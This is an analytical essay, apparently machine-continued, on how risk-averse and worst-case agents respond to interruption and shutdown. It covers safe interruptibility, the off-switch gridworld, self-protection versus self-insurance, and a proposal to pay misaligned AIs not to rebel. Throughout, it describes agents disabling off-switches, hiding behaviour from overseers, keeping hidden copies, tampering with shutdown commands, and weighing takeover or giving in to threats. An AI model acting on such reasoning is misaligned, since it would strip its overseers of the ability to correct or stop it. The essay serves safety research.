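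In a small grid-world example, the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The learning method treats any run shorter than the full episode as having the lowest return. The agent therefore learns to go to the key under all three wrong rewards, because reaching it keeps the run going.

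Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, meaning that the agent stays within the situations the recordings cover. It can make an agent safer. If supervisors stopped every dangerous run, the agent learns to avoid the behaviour that led them to step in. The same preference for longer runs could also favour disabling an off-switch, if some recorded runs lasted longer because somebody had disabled it. Li and colleagues caution that a bias in the data may work against what the user wants.

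### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

An agent that learns by acting must learn from experience how much reward it loses when it is interrupted, and the designer can influence what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its designers value the outdoor work more.

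"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as an override of the agent's action. The environment stays the same, but the agent temporarily follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, instead of its own. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated overrides, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The agent also has to keep exploring, so some overrides must fail at first, although their success rate can rise towards 100%. This definition covers only temporary interruptions, because an agent can't keep learning after a permanent shutdown.

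Two standard algorithms show what the definition requires. Both keep a table Q(s, a) with the estimated long-run value of each action a in each state s. When action a leads to state s′ with a reward r, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

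Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, which an override changes, so it lowers its estimate for states that lead to interruptions. Q-learning does not, because it uses the best available action, which an override leaves unchanged. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it continues to try every action in every state, and that Sarsa is not. They make a small correction to Sarsa so that, when an override occurs, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

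They give an example with a discount factor of 0.5. One route earns 0.9 per step with no interruptions, for a total value of 1.8. A second route earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2, unless overseers override the agent. If they do so at least half the time, the second route is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still settles on the second route, whereas Sarsa learns to avoid it. A safely interruptible agent thus gives up reward because its learning rule doesn't account for interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapts the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

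Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts a whole policy according to the reward it collects. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a method that maximises collected reward responds to overrides. An interrupted run collects less reward, so the search moves towards policies that avoid interruption.

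### Whether cautious updates keep the property

Robust Q-learning changes only part of the Q-learning target. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) developed a version that learns from one transition at a time. With a contamination set, its target is

r + γ [ (1 − ρ) max Q(s′, a′) + ρ × the value of the worst state ].

The robust update still does not include the action that follows an override. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies the method as off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. If every interruption is an override, robust Q-learning should ignore interruptions just as ordinary Q-learning does. This is an inference from the form of the update, since Orseau and Armstrong's theorem covers only ordinary Q-learning.

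If the table includes shutdown as a state and no other state is worse, the last term makes the update count a chance of shutdown at every step, even if nobody has ever interrupted the agent. As before, this gives the agent a reason to disable the switch only if doing so lowers ρ.

CVaR is riskier when an algorithm estimates it from the returns of whole episodes, as some policy-search methods do. Suppose overseers interrupt 1% of episodes and those episodes have the lowest returns. Interrupted episodes then make up 20% of the worst 5%, compared with 1% of the episodes in an ordinary average. If overseers interrupt 5% of episodes, an algorithm that learns from the worst 5% learns only from interrupted episodes. It would have a strong incentive to find policies that avoid interruption and little information about how well it does the task when nobody intervenes.

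Whether a cautious agent learns to avoid interruption depends first on whether the designer represents interruptions as overrides of the agent's actions or as events in the environment, and on which next action the learning update uses. If interruptions do affect the agent's estimates, the risk measure determines how much weight they get.

### The off-switch gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a DeepMind team (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built a set of small grid environments, including one that tests how an agent responds to an off-switch. The agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal, and one tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere, but this makes the route longer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, including those it spends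 frozen. The team wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they measured safety by counting only the reward from uninterrupted episodes, where the detour to the button lowers the score.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports tests of two deep-learning agents, each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, with the worst quarter of the runs discarded. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not react to the interruptions. Rainbow's result depended on how it was implemented. When an interruption forced the agent to move up, Rainbow had to record that action instead of the move left it had proposed.

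Langlois and Everitt later ran the test with four algorithms. Q-learning left the switch alone, as did a version of Sarsa that draws the next action in its update from its own policy. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which searches for policies that collect more reward, disabled the switch. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky makes the agent's later actions partly random. The two algorithms that left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. A learning rule that ignores overrides also ignores damage to the agent's control over its actions, unless the designer represents the damage as part of the environment.

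None of these agents used a worst-case rule, and the original test could not have shown the effect of one. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an uninterrupted episode returns 42 points in 8 steps without the button and 38 points in 12 steps with it. In the original version, an interrupted agent loses a point per step for 100 steps and ends at −100. Skipping the button therefore has an expected return of −29, while pressing it gives a sure 38. Pressing gains 67 points for an expected-return maximiser and 138 for a maximin agent, or for a CVaR agent with an alpha of 50% or less. All of them press the button, so A2C's behaviour is not a sign of unusual caution.

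Leike and colleagues also suggested risk-sensitive methods for other environments in the same set, where agents must avoid lava or water. They did not test how those methods would affect behavior around the off-switch. A designer who followed the suggestion could improve an agent's scores on lava and water while giving it a stronger reason to press the button.

### What experiments since 2025 have measured

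No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent with a CVaR, entropic or robust objective and measured whether it avoids interruption. The closest studies cover other parts of the problem.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies risk-neutral agents that are stopped when their budget runs out. Agents with low budgets become cautious if they have many steps left, because surviving gives them more time to earn. Near the end they can become reckless, because they do not have to cover losses beyond their remaining budget. In one example, an assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left. A moderate answer has a 10% chance of costing 20 and otherwise earns 10. An extreme answer has a 5% chance of costing 100 and otherwise earns 10. The moderate answer has the higher expected reward,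 7 against 4.5. But the assistant can lose only its budget of 10, which changes the expected rewards to 8 and 9, so it chooses the extreme answer. Asking the user for more detail would earn a certain 1. A maximin agent would ask, because either answer could lose 10. Forced termination can therefore make a risk-neutral agent take more risk in a situation where a worst-case agent would take less.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) study simulated drones whose controllers keep a memory of past observations. When a supervisor temporarily takes over the steering, collisions become more likely after the controller gets it back, partly because the takeover has disturbed its memory. Their best redesign cuts these collisions by 74%. The study measures how well the drones fly after an interruption,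 not whether they try to prevent one. It still shows that safe interruptibility leaves out part of the problem, since an agent with no incentive to avoid overrides may behave dangerously when they end.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models, since overtaken by newer ones, on text versions of the gridworlds. The prompts gave the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the rewards or the interruption tile. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored about 41 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it. A high score on this test can therefore come from misunderstanding the tile.

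The off-switch gridworld could test whether risk-sensitive learning magnifies the threat of interruption if the experimenter lowered the chance of interruption. The agent loses 4 points by pressing the button that disables interruption, and 142 points if it is interrupted. An expected-return maximiser should press the button only if the chance of interruption is above about 2.8%, whereas a CVaR agent with an alpha of 5% should press it above about 0.14%. At a chance of 1%, only the CVaR agent should press it, provided that both agents use learning rules that take interruptions into account.

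## Preventing shutdown versus preparing for it

Premise 3 of the argument is that the agent can make shutdown less likely or less bad. A cautious agent may want to do one and refuse to do the other. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished the two in 1972. Self-protection means paying to make a loss less likely, for example by installing a burglar alarm. Self-insurance means paying to make the loss smaller if it happens, for example by fitting sprinklers that contain a fire.

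An agent protects itself against shutdown when it disables the switch, hides behaviour that would alarm its overseers, or persuades them that they still need it. It insures itself when it finishes its most valuable work early, stores results where other people can use them, or trains a successor. It can protect itself against modification by behaving well during tests, and insure itself by keeping a backup of its present goals. Both self-protection and self-insurance can be forms of resistance. An agent that leaves handover notes can still be fully shut down, but one that keeps a hidden copy running can't, so a preference for self-insurance doesn't by itself make an agent safe.

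### Cutting the chance or cutting the loss

Suppose an agent has 100 units of value and faces a 50% chance of a shutdown that would destroy 80 of them. The other 20 are finished work that stays useful after the agent stops. It can spend 10 units on one of three measures, and it loses those 10 whether or not the shutdown happens.

| Option | Possible results | Mean | Equivalent sure amount, square-root utility | Average of worst 20% | Worst case |
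|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 or 20 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 20 |
| Cut the chance to 20% | 90 or 10 | 74 | 68 | 10 | 10 |
| Halve the loss | 90 or 50 | 70 | 69 | 50 | 50 |
| Remove the threat | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the risk of shutdown cannot be removed completely, an expected-value maximiser reduces its probability. A maximin agent refuses to do this, even though it would raise expected value, because its worst case would fall from 20 to 10. It chooses to halve the loss instead. An agent with square-root utility would accept either measure but slightly prefers halving the loss. A CVaR agent makes the same choice as the maximin agent when alpha is 20%, accepts the lower probability once alpha exceeds about 23%, and prefers it to the smaller loss above 40%.

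The maximin agent would give up as much as 40 to halve the loss and as much as 80 to remove the threat. It therefore rejects partial resistance and wants either to remove the threat completely or to reduce the loss. The reduction has to be certain, because if the successor might fail to take over, the worst case after the sacrifice is 10 again, and the agent refuses. Buyers of ordinary insurance face a similar problem when the insurer may not pay, and *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that ambiguity aversion then lowers the demand for cover.

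Overseers could also reduce the loss from shutdown themselves. If they guaranteed to preserve half of what shutdown would destroy, the most a maximin agent would give up to remove the threat would drop from 80 to 40. This result may not generalise. In the economics of insurance, Ehrlich and Becker found that bought insurance replaces self-insurance but can go together with more self-protection, as Courbage (2001) recalls in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*.

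### Why more caution can mean less prevention

The conflict between caution and prevention also arises for agents that maximise expected utility. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance but do not necessarily buy more self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed the reason. Paying for self-protection "decreases income in all states equally" (quoted in Peter, 2024, *The economics of self-protection*), so someone who pays and suffers the loss anyway ends up poorer than if they had never paid. Self-insurance moves resources from the good outcome to the bad one, which is what a risk-averse person wants.

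Peter isolates the effect with an example. A person has 200 and a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. The average outcome is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same. But paying replaces a moderate chance of doing well with a moderate chance of doing very badly, with 70 left instead of 100. People refuse to pay if the third derivative of their utility function is positive, a trait economists call prudence or downside risk aversion. Square-root utility has this trait.

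The entropic risk measure from the previous section makes it possible to follow one agent as its caution, θ, increases. If a shutdown costs L, the most this agent would pay to cut its chance from p₀ to p₁ is

(1/θ) ln [ (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(θL)) / (1 − p₁ + p₁ exp(θL)) ].

For large θ, this is close to (1/θ) ln(p₀/p₁), which shrinks towards zero as θ grows. With the figures from the example, the agent would pay at most the following amounts for each measure.

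| Degree of caution | Cut the chance from 50% to 20% | Halve the loss | Remove the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| θ = 0.01 | 26 | 26 | 48 |
| θ = 0.05 | 17 | 38 | 67 |
| θ = 0.1 | 9 | 40 | 73 |
| θ = 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 79 |
| Maximin | 0 | 40 | 80 |

As an agent becomes more cautious, the amount it would give up for a lower chance of shutdown first rises and then falls to zero. The other two amounts only rise.

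Caution can do more to encourage prevention when the threat is rare. Halving a 2% chance of the same loss is worth 0.8 to an expected-value maximiser and 6 to the agent with θ = 0.05, but only 1.4 at θ = 0.5 and nothing to a maximin agent. Jullien, Salanié and Salanié proved more generally in 1999 that a more risk-averse person chooses more self-protection only if the less risk-averse person's choice leaves the chance of loss below a threshold. Peter warns that the threshold depends on both people's preferences, which makes it hard to apply.

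An impossibility result by Sweeney and Beard is more damaging to the argument about shutdown. They showed that, of any two expected-utility maximisers, neither buys more self-protection regardless of what the available measures cost and achieve. The first spends more on some measures and the second spends more on others. It is therefore not generally true that more cautious agents resist more, even when they maximise expected utility rather than follow a worst-case rule.

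Experiments with people give the theory some support. Peter reviews two experiments in which prudence lowered self-protection and risk aversion had no effect, and a third in which risk aversion raised self-protection, especially when the chance of loss was below 50%.

### When the agent does not know the odds

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, study an agent that considers several scenarios for the chance of a loss and gives extra weight to those where its expected utility is low. The agent then behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that believes the loss is more likely than its average estimate implies, which makes self-insurance more attractive. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, proved this for two outcomes. Alary and colleagues extend it to more,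 provided that the ambiguity concerns only the chance of the insured outcome and that this outcome is bad enough.

The two papers reach opposite results on self-protection because they assume the agent can buy different kinds of measure. Alary and colleagues consider one that lowers the chance of loss by the same number of percentage points in every scenario. Its benefit is therefore fixed, but the money spent on it matters more if the loss happens anyway. A pessimistic agent thinks that outcome more likely, so it buys less. Snow's measure lowers the chance by the same proportion in every scenario, so it helps most in the worst one and narrows the range of possible chances. An ambiguity-averse agent buys more of it.

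The maxmin rule gives the same pattern in the running example. Suppose the agent has square-root utility and knows only that the chance of shutdown is between 30% and 70%.

| Measure | Most it would pay, chance known to be 50% | Most it would pay, chance between 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the loss | 25.7 | 32.6 |
| Cut the chance by 30 percentage points | 19.9 | 17.2 |
| Cut the chance by three-fifths | 19.9 | 20 |

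The last figure is 20 only because the agent would have nothing left after a shutdown if it spent more.

An agent that fixes one fault its overseers have complained about removes one reason for shutdown but leaves the unknown reasons in place, which is closer to the case Alary and colleagues describe. An agent that intercepts a fixed share of all shutdown commands fits Snow's case. Ambiguity aversion may therefore make an agent less inclined to address particular complaints and more inclined to tamper with the switch, which is worse for safety. This is an inference from the two models, and there is little human evidence on the underlying effect. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports an experiment in which people without access to insurance invested more in precaution when they knew the chance of loss than when it was ambiguous, but Peter cites another in which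 ambiguity aversion had no effect.

### What resources are worth after shutdown

In the cases so far, any resources the agent used for resistance would have helped its goal even after a shutdown. If shutdown instead scores zero however much the agent has saved, as in the off-switch example, using those resources doesn't lower its score if it is shut down anyway. Peter describes a similar arrangement in which a client pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds.

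The effect of caution on partial resistance then reverses. Suppose continuing is worth 100 minus whatever the agent spent. To cut the chance of shutdown from 50% to 20%, an expected-value maximiser would spend up to 37.5, the agent with square-root utility up to 61, and the entropic agent up to 81 at θ = 0.05 and 98 at θ = 0.5. A maximin agent still has no reason to spend anything, but it now has no reason to refuse either, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. A designer can't infer from this indifference that other very cautious agents won't resist shutdown.

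Economists have studied this difference in work on what people pay to avoid death. Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that a market can price and leaves out irreplaceable ones. In the standard model of mortality risk, a person with wealth w and a chance p of dying has the expected utility

(1 − p) uₐ(w) + p u_d(w),

where uₐ is the utility of wealth if the person lives and u_d its utility if the person dies, usually because heirs receive it. For an agent, the bequest is whatever its resources and finished work still do for its goal once it has stopped. The rate at which the person will trade wealth for a small reduction in the chance of death is

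[uₐ(w) − u_d(w)] / [(1 − p) uₐ′(w) + p u_d′(w)].

Economists call this rate the value of a statistical life. The numerator is the utility lost by dying, and the denominator is the expected utility lost by giving up one unit of wealth.

In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) ask whether risk aversion raises these values. They compare people who put the same monetary value on staying alive and assume that a person with no wealth would be indifferent between living and dying. The effect of risk aversion depends on the bequest.

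| Value of an extra unit of wealth after death | Payment to remove the risk entirely | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Rises | Rises |
| Positive and constant | Rises | Rises at low risk, can fall at high risk |
| Varies with wealth | Unclear | Unclear |

These results also depend on what the comparison holds fixed. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt construct a risk-averse person who has the same value of a statistical life as a risk-neutral person but pays less to remove the risk. Similarly, the claim that a worst-case agent will give up more than an expected-utility maximiser is incomplete without specifying in what sense shutdown is equally bad for both.

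The standard model also assumes that people are risk-neutral about how long they live. Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, drop this assumption and estimate that current practice gives too little weight to mortality risks for the young. A worst-case agent that scores its total output could similarly care most about shutdown early in its run, when it has finished little work.

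*The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) shows that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life if extra wealth is worth more to a living person than to a dead one. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if death were more likely, and so expects to have less use for the money. This is what economists call the dead-anyway effect, and it is usually small. When wealth is worthless after death, the value of a statistical life is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the perceived risk of death, so doubling that risk from 1% to 2% raises the value by about 1%. The effect in Treich's numerical example is also too small to justify the large margins that environmental regulators seem to add for ambiguity. An earlier version of the paper (2008) adds that the effect on people's efforts to protect themselves is unclear, because ambiguity aversion lowers the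 cost of effort but may also lower its benefit.

Treich's result and that of Alary and colleagues follow from the same reasoning, though they look contradictory. Pessimism makes an agent plan more for the bad outcome. The agent therefore spends less on prevention if a unit of resources is worth more in that outcome, as it is to someone who has just lost most of their wealth, and spends more if it is worth less, as it is to someone who has died without heirs. For an AI agent, the effect depends on whether the resources it leaves behind can still serve its goal. If overseers confiscate or delete everything at shutdown, the agent has no reason to save resources for afterward, and may therefore give up less by using them to resist.

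### The fear of ruin

The simplest measure of how much an agent would pay to avoid ruin comes from Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, who introduced it in 1977. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, derive it from an agent that has wealth w and would lose all of it with probability p. The most it will pay to remove the risk is the amount z that satisfies

u(w − z) = (1 − p) u(w) + p u(0).

Differentiating both sides with respect to p, at p = 0 where z is also 0, gives

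−u′(w) z′(0) = u(0) − u(w).

For a small risk, z is therefore about p × [u(w) − u(0)] / u′(w). If u(0) = 0, the multiplier of p is u(w)/u′(w), which is the fear of ruin. The numerator is the utility the agent would lose in ruin, and the denominator is the marginal utility of its current wealth.

With wealth of 100, the fear of ruin is 100 for a risk-neutral agent and 200 for one with square-root utility. It is about 2,950 for an agent with the exponential utility 1 − exp(−0.05w), which makes the same choices as the entropic agent with θ = 0.05. This agent would pay about 2.9 to remove a 0.1% chance of ruin, close to the exact figure of 2.8 in the previous section. Foncel and Treich prove that an agent that is more risk-averse in the usual sense always has more fear of ruin, but an agent with more fear of ruin is not always more risk-averse.

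The measure assumes that ruin has a finite score and that this score doesn't depend on how much the agent spent beforehand, so the agent places no value on a bequest. With logarithmic utility, u(0) is minus infinity and the fear of ruin is infinite. Such an agent would give up anything short of its whole wealth to remove the threat. If it could only reduce the chance of ruin, its expected utility would remain minus infinity, and it would have no reason to pay. An infinite penalty for shutdown therefore makes an expected-utility maximiser behave like an agent that follows maximin.

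Foncel and Treich also apply the measure to contests and negotiations. In their contest, two sides divide their resources between production and arms, the winner takes a prize that depends on what both have left for production, and the loser gets zero. If the prize depends equally on both sides' remaining resources, the side with more fear of ruin arms more heavily and is more likely to win. In a negotiation, the side with more fear of ruin gets less. If two parties are dividing 100 and both get nothing unless they agree, the standard Nash solution, which maximises the product of their utilities, gives a risk-neutral party about 67 and a party with square-root utility about 33. An agent with more fear of shutdown may therefore fight harder in a contest it can't avoid, yet accept worse terms if its overseers offer an agreement and refusing would mean shutdown.

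## When resistance is itself the gamble

In the previous section, resistance used some of the agent's resources but never caused the shutdown it was meant to prevent. A real attempt can fail, and overseers who catch an agent tampering with its off-switch may shut it down at once. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily. Without that assumption, the AI's trade-offs become much more complex.

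Suppose an agent scores 100 if it keeps running and 0 if its overseers shut it down. If it leaves its off switch alone, the chance of shutdown is 10%. If it tampers with the switch, it has an 80% chance of removing the threat and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. An expected-utility maximiser leaves the switch alone, and concave utility does not change that, because both options lead to the same two outcomes and the agent picks the better odds. Risk aversion makes a difference only if successful resistance is worth more to the agent than cooperating and being left running, for example because resistance would bring it vast resources instead of a modest income.

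### Paying an AI not to rebel

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill built a safety proposal on this difference in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026. They consider an AI with a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. If it pursues that goal openly, the developers will modify it or shut it down. Rebellion is its only hope of making many paperclips, and it has little to lose by trying. They propose that developers pay the AI for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes. The AI would then have something to lose, because it would forfeit the payments if it rebelled and failed.

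A risk-neutral AI would be far too expensive. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half of the universe's resources, even if it fully trusted the offer. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α is its degree of risk aversion. This is the exponential utility function from the previous section, with α in place of θ. The proposal applies it to the AI's resources, whereas risk-averse reinforcement learning, as Forethought notes, concerns the score used in training.

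In the main example, α is 0.01. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which would bring an arbitrarily large wealth W, and failure leaves the AI with $0. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay the promised sum x and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Since utility never reaches 1, the expected utility of rebelling is always below 0.5. The AI prefers to cooperate, however large W is, if

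0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) ≥ 0.5.

This requires exp(−0.01x) to be at most 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so x must be at least 100 × ln 51, which is about 393.2. An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

For a chance of payment p and a chance of successful rebellion q, the same steps give

x ≥ (1/α) × ln [ p / (p − q) ].

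The next table uses this formula with a 50% chance of successful rebellion.

| Chance that developers pay | Offer needed, α = 0.01 | Share of the universe a risk-neutral AI would want |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 | 50% |
| 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% |
| 50% or less | No offer is certain to be enough | The whole universe or more |

The sums are small because $394 already gives this AI 98% of the utility it could get from owning everything. The choice then depends almost entirely on whether payment is more likely than victory. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, in case developers misjudge the AI's trust or its risk aversion. It also recommends paying every running copy, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others.

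### Why constant absolute risk aversion

Concave utility alone would not keep the price low. The agent with square-root utility from earlier sections would want a quarter of W even if it were certain of payment, and 96% of W if the chance of payment were 51%. Unlike the exponential function, which has a ceiling, the square root grows without limit, so a large enough prize can always tempt that agent to rebel.

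Forethought's function also has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, so the agent accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. Adding a sum s to its wealth in every outcome multiplies each exponential term by exp(−αs), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Saving money therefore doesn't make the AI more willing to take risks. Trainers can also work out which gamble the AI should choose without knowing how much it already has or expects to receive.

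A capable AI might still decide on reflection to stop preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought accepts that this preference seems unwise but sees nothing that would push the AI to give it up. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so nobody can drain its wealth through a series of trades it accepts one by one. Facing many similar choices also gives it no reason to become risk-neutral, because if it would reject each of several independent gambles on its own, it would also reject them as a set.

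More risk aversion can make an AI less safe. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. At α = 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the AI steals. As α rises, the utility of even a tiny sum approaches 1, so the AI's choice depends more on the chance of getting something and less on the amount.

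Much lower values of α can still work. When α is one millionth, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the offer in the main example rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could be affordable if the AI's work were valuable enough.

### Taking over to prevent a catastrophe

An AI that strongly dislikes bad outcomes might take over to prevent them. Forethought tests this objection with an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus red ones. Each dollar buys one blue paperclip, and the utility function is the same as before. This AI would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

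Now suppose there is an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent it completely. An AI that has received its $394 can't prevent it, but can make 394 blue paperclips to offset part of the damage.

| Outcome | Rebel | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 90% | 80% |
| Catastrophe, partly offset by payment | 0% | 10.2% |
| Catastrophe with no payment | 10% | 9.8% |

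Rebellion halves the chance of a catastrophe, yet the AI cooperates. On its scale, 394 blue paperclips remove about 98% of the disutility of 2,000 red ones, because the disutility grows exponentially with the number of red paperclips that remain. If an unmitigated catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm, rebelling has an expected harm of 0.1, and cooperating has

0.098 + 0.102 × exp(−3.94) ≈ 0.09998.

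The margin is tiny, but the harm is large enough to outweigh everything else. The smallest sufficient offer is again about $393, because the catastrophe is independent of the AI's choice and reduces the relevant probabilities for both options by the same factor.

This reply works only if the AI can use its payment in the worlds where the catastrophe happens. If m is the chance that a payment would still help in such a world, cooperation can win only if p × m is greater than q. With the figures above, m must exceed 98%. If the AI trusted the developers at 90% instead of 51%, m would only need to exceed 56%.

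Forethought expects the AI to spend its money early on its own goals. This makes sense if the goal is making paperclips, which still count after a catastrophe, but less sense for a goal the catastrophe would wipe out, such as preserving a particular archive. The catastrophe may also make payment less likely, for instance if a war destroys both the archive and the company that owes the money. The next section covers how the same probability affects whether the AI disobeys instructions in order to avert harm.

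### Taking over to make the future predictable

Cooperation might also be riskier than it looks. If the AI spends its wages on paperclips, its purchases slightly change where people are and when they meet, which changes who is born and what they later produce. The effect on the long-run number of paperclips could be large in either direction. Taking over would leave the AI less exposed to these accidents, so an AI that dislikes uncertainty has a reason to rebel.

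Forethought models this by adding a random number of paperclips, drawn from the same distribution each time, to every outcome except successful rebellion. In this example, a successful rebellion yields only 1,000 paperclips, so that the effect of uncertainty is large enough to measure. The AI needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips without the uncertainty and 393.18 with unlimited uncertainty.

The difference is small because a failed rebellion exposes the AI to the same uncertainty. Let M be the average of exp(−αY), which grows as large losses become more likely. Uncertainty contributes 0.5 × M to the expected disutility of rebelling, and

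[0.49 + 0.51 × exp(−αx)] × M

to that of cooperating. At an offer of 393.18 the bracket equals 0.5, so uncertainty harms both options equally. Any higher offer makes it count more heavily against rebellion.

The result depends on Y having the same distribution in every outcome. But a failed rebellion might frighten governments into halting AI development, which could make the future more predictable than it would be after unpaid cooperation. If M were more than about 2% larger after unpaid cooperation than after a failed rebellion, uncertainty could outweigh any payment. With 90% trust in the developers, M could be up to five times as large before that became possible. Both of Forethought's replies are therefore much stronger if the AI's trust in the developers is well above the 51% in the example.

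### Criticism and replies

Neither reply works for an AI that is nearly certain of winning. When a reader of Forethought's proposal raised this on LessWrong, Thornley agreed about extremely powerful AIs. The hope is that developers can first pay less powerful ones to help align their successors. Those AIs may doubt their chances because an apparent opportunity to rebel could be a test or be monitored. According to Thornley, an AI sure of receiving a salary worth $800 would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97%. If it is only 90% confident that the developers will pay, the threshold falls to about 90%. Alex Mallen, another commenter, sees the proposal as a possible backup for AIs with less than roughly an 80% chance of success, if misalignment seems very likely and developers can't pause.

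In the same discussion of Forethought's proposal, Wei Dai argued that the developers are themselves a continuing danger to the AI, because an error or a change of policy could one day leave it with nothing. An escape attempt risks detection once, while this danger accumulates. At 1% a year, it reaches about 40% over 50 years, so the AI might accept a 10% risk of detection. Thornley replied that a CARA agent mainly wants its next $400. At $10 a day it would have that within 40 days, during which the risk is only about 0.1%. This is a good reply if the AI can spend each payment on something that lasts, but Wei Dai's objection still applies if the AI has to keep its savings safe for decades.

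Another commenter argued that other AIs might be gaining power in the meantime, so waiting isn't safe either. In the formula, rivals lower the chance that a payment will keep its value. They may also lower the chance that a rebellion succeeds, so they could make the AI either more or less likely to rebel.

Outsiders would find it hard to bribe a CARA agent. If it gives them a 50% chance of keeping their word, it turns down the whole universe from them in favour of a 51% chance of $394 from its developers. Wei Dai suggested that threats might work better. An adversary could tell the AI to help it secretly or see space filled with red paperclips. In Thornley's model, the AI compares two ratios:

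- how many times likelier the adversary is to carry out the threat if the AI refuses than if it complies;
- how many times likelier the AI is to be unable to offset the harm if it complies than if it refuses.

The AI gives in if the first ratio is larger than the second. Wei Dai pointed out that the adversary therefore needs very little credibility. Chances of 0.02% and 0.01% give a first ratio of 2, and the second is about 1 if nothing could offset the harm. Thornley answered that developers could pay the AI for reporting threats or make smaller threats of their own, but he was unsure whether they would find making threats ethically acceptable. The weakness arises because the utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound when the AI's goal includes things it hates.

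Steven Byrnes objected that an AI willing to accept a later catastrophe in return for $500 now might also give its developers bad advice that they want to hear. In his example, flattering advice always earns the $500 but leads to disaster, while honest advice earns it only if people accept the plan. Thornley replied that the developers would pay the $500 whether or not they adopted the AI's plan, as long as it followed instructions and they did not catch it doing anything suspicious. They would add a bonus later if they survived and approved of the work. Honest advice then does at least as well as flattery, provided the AI trusts the developers to recognise good work eventually.

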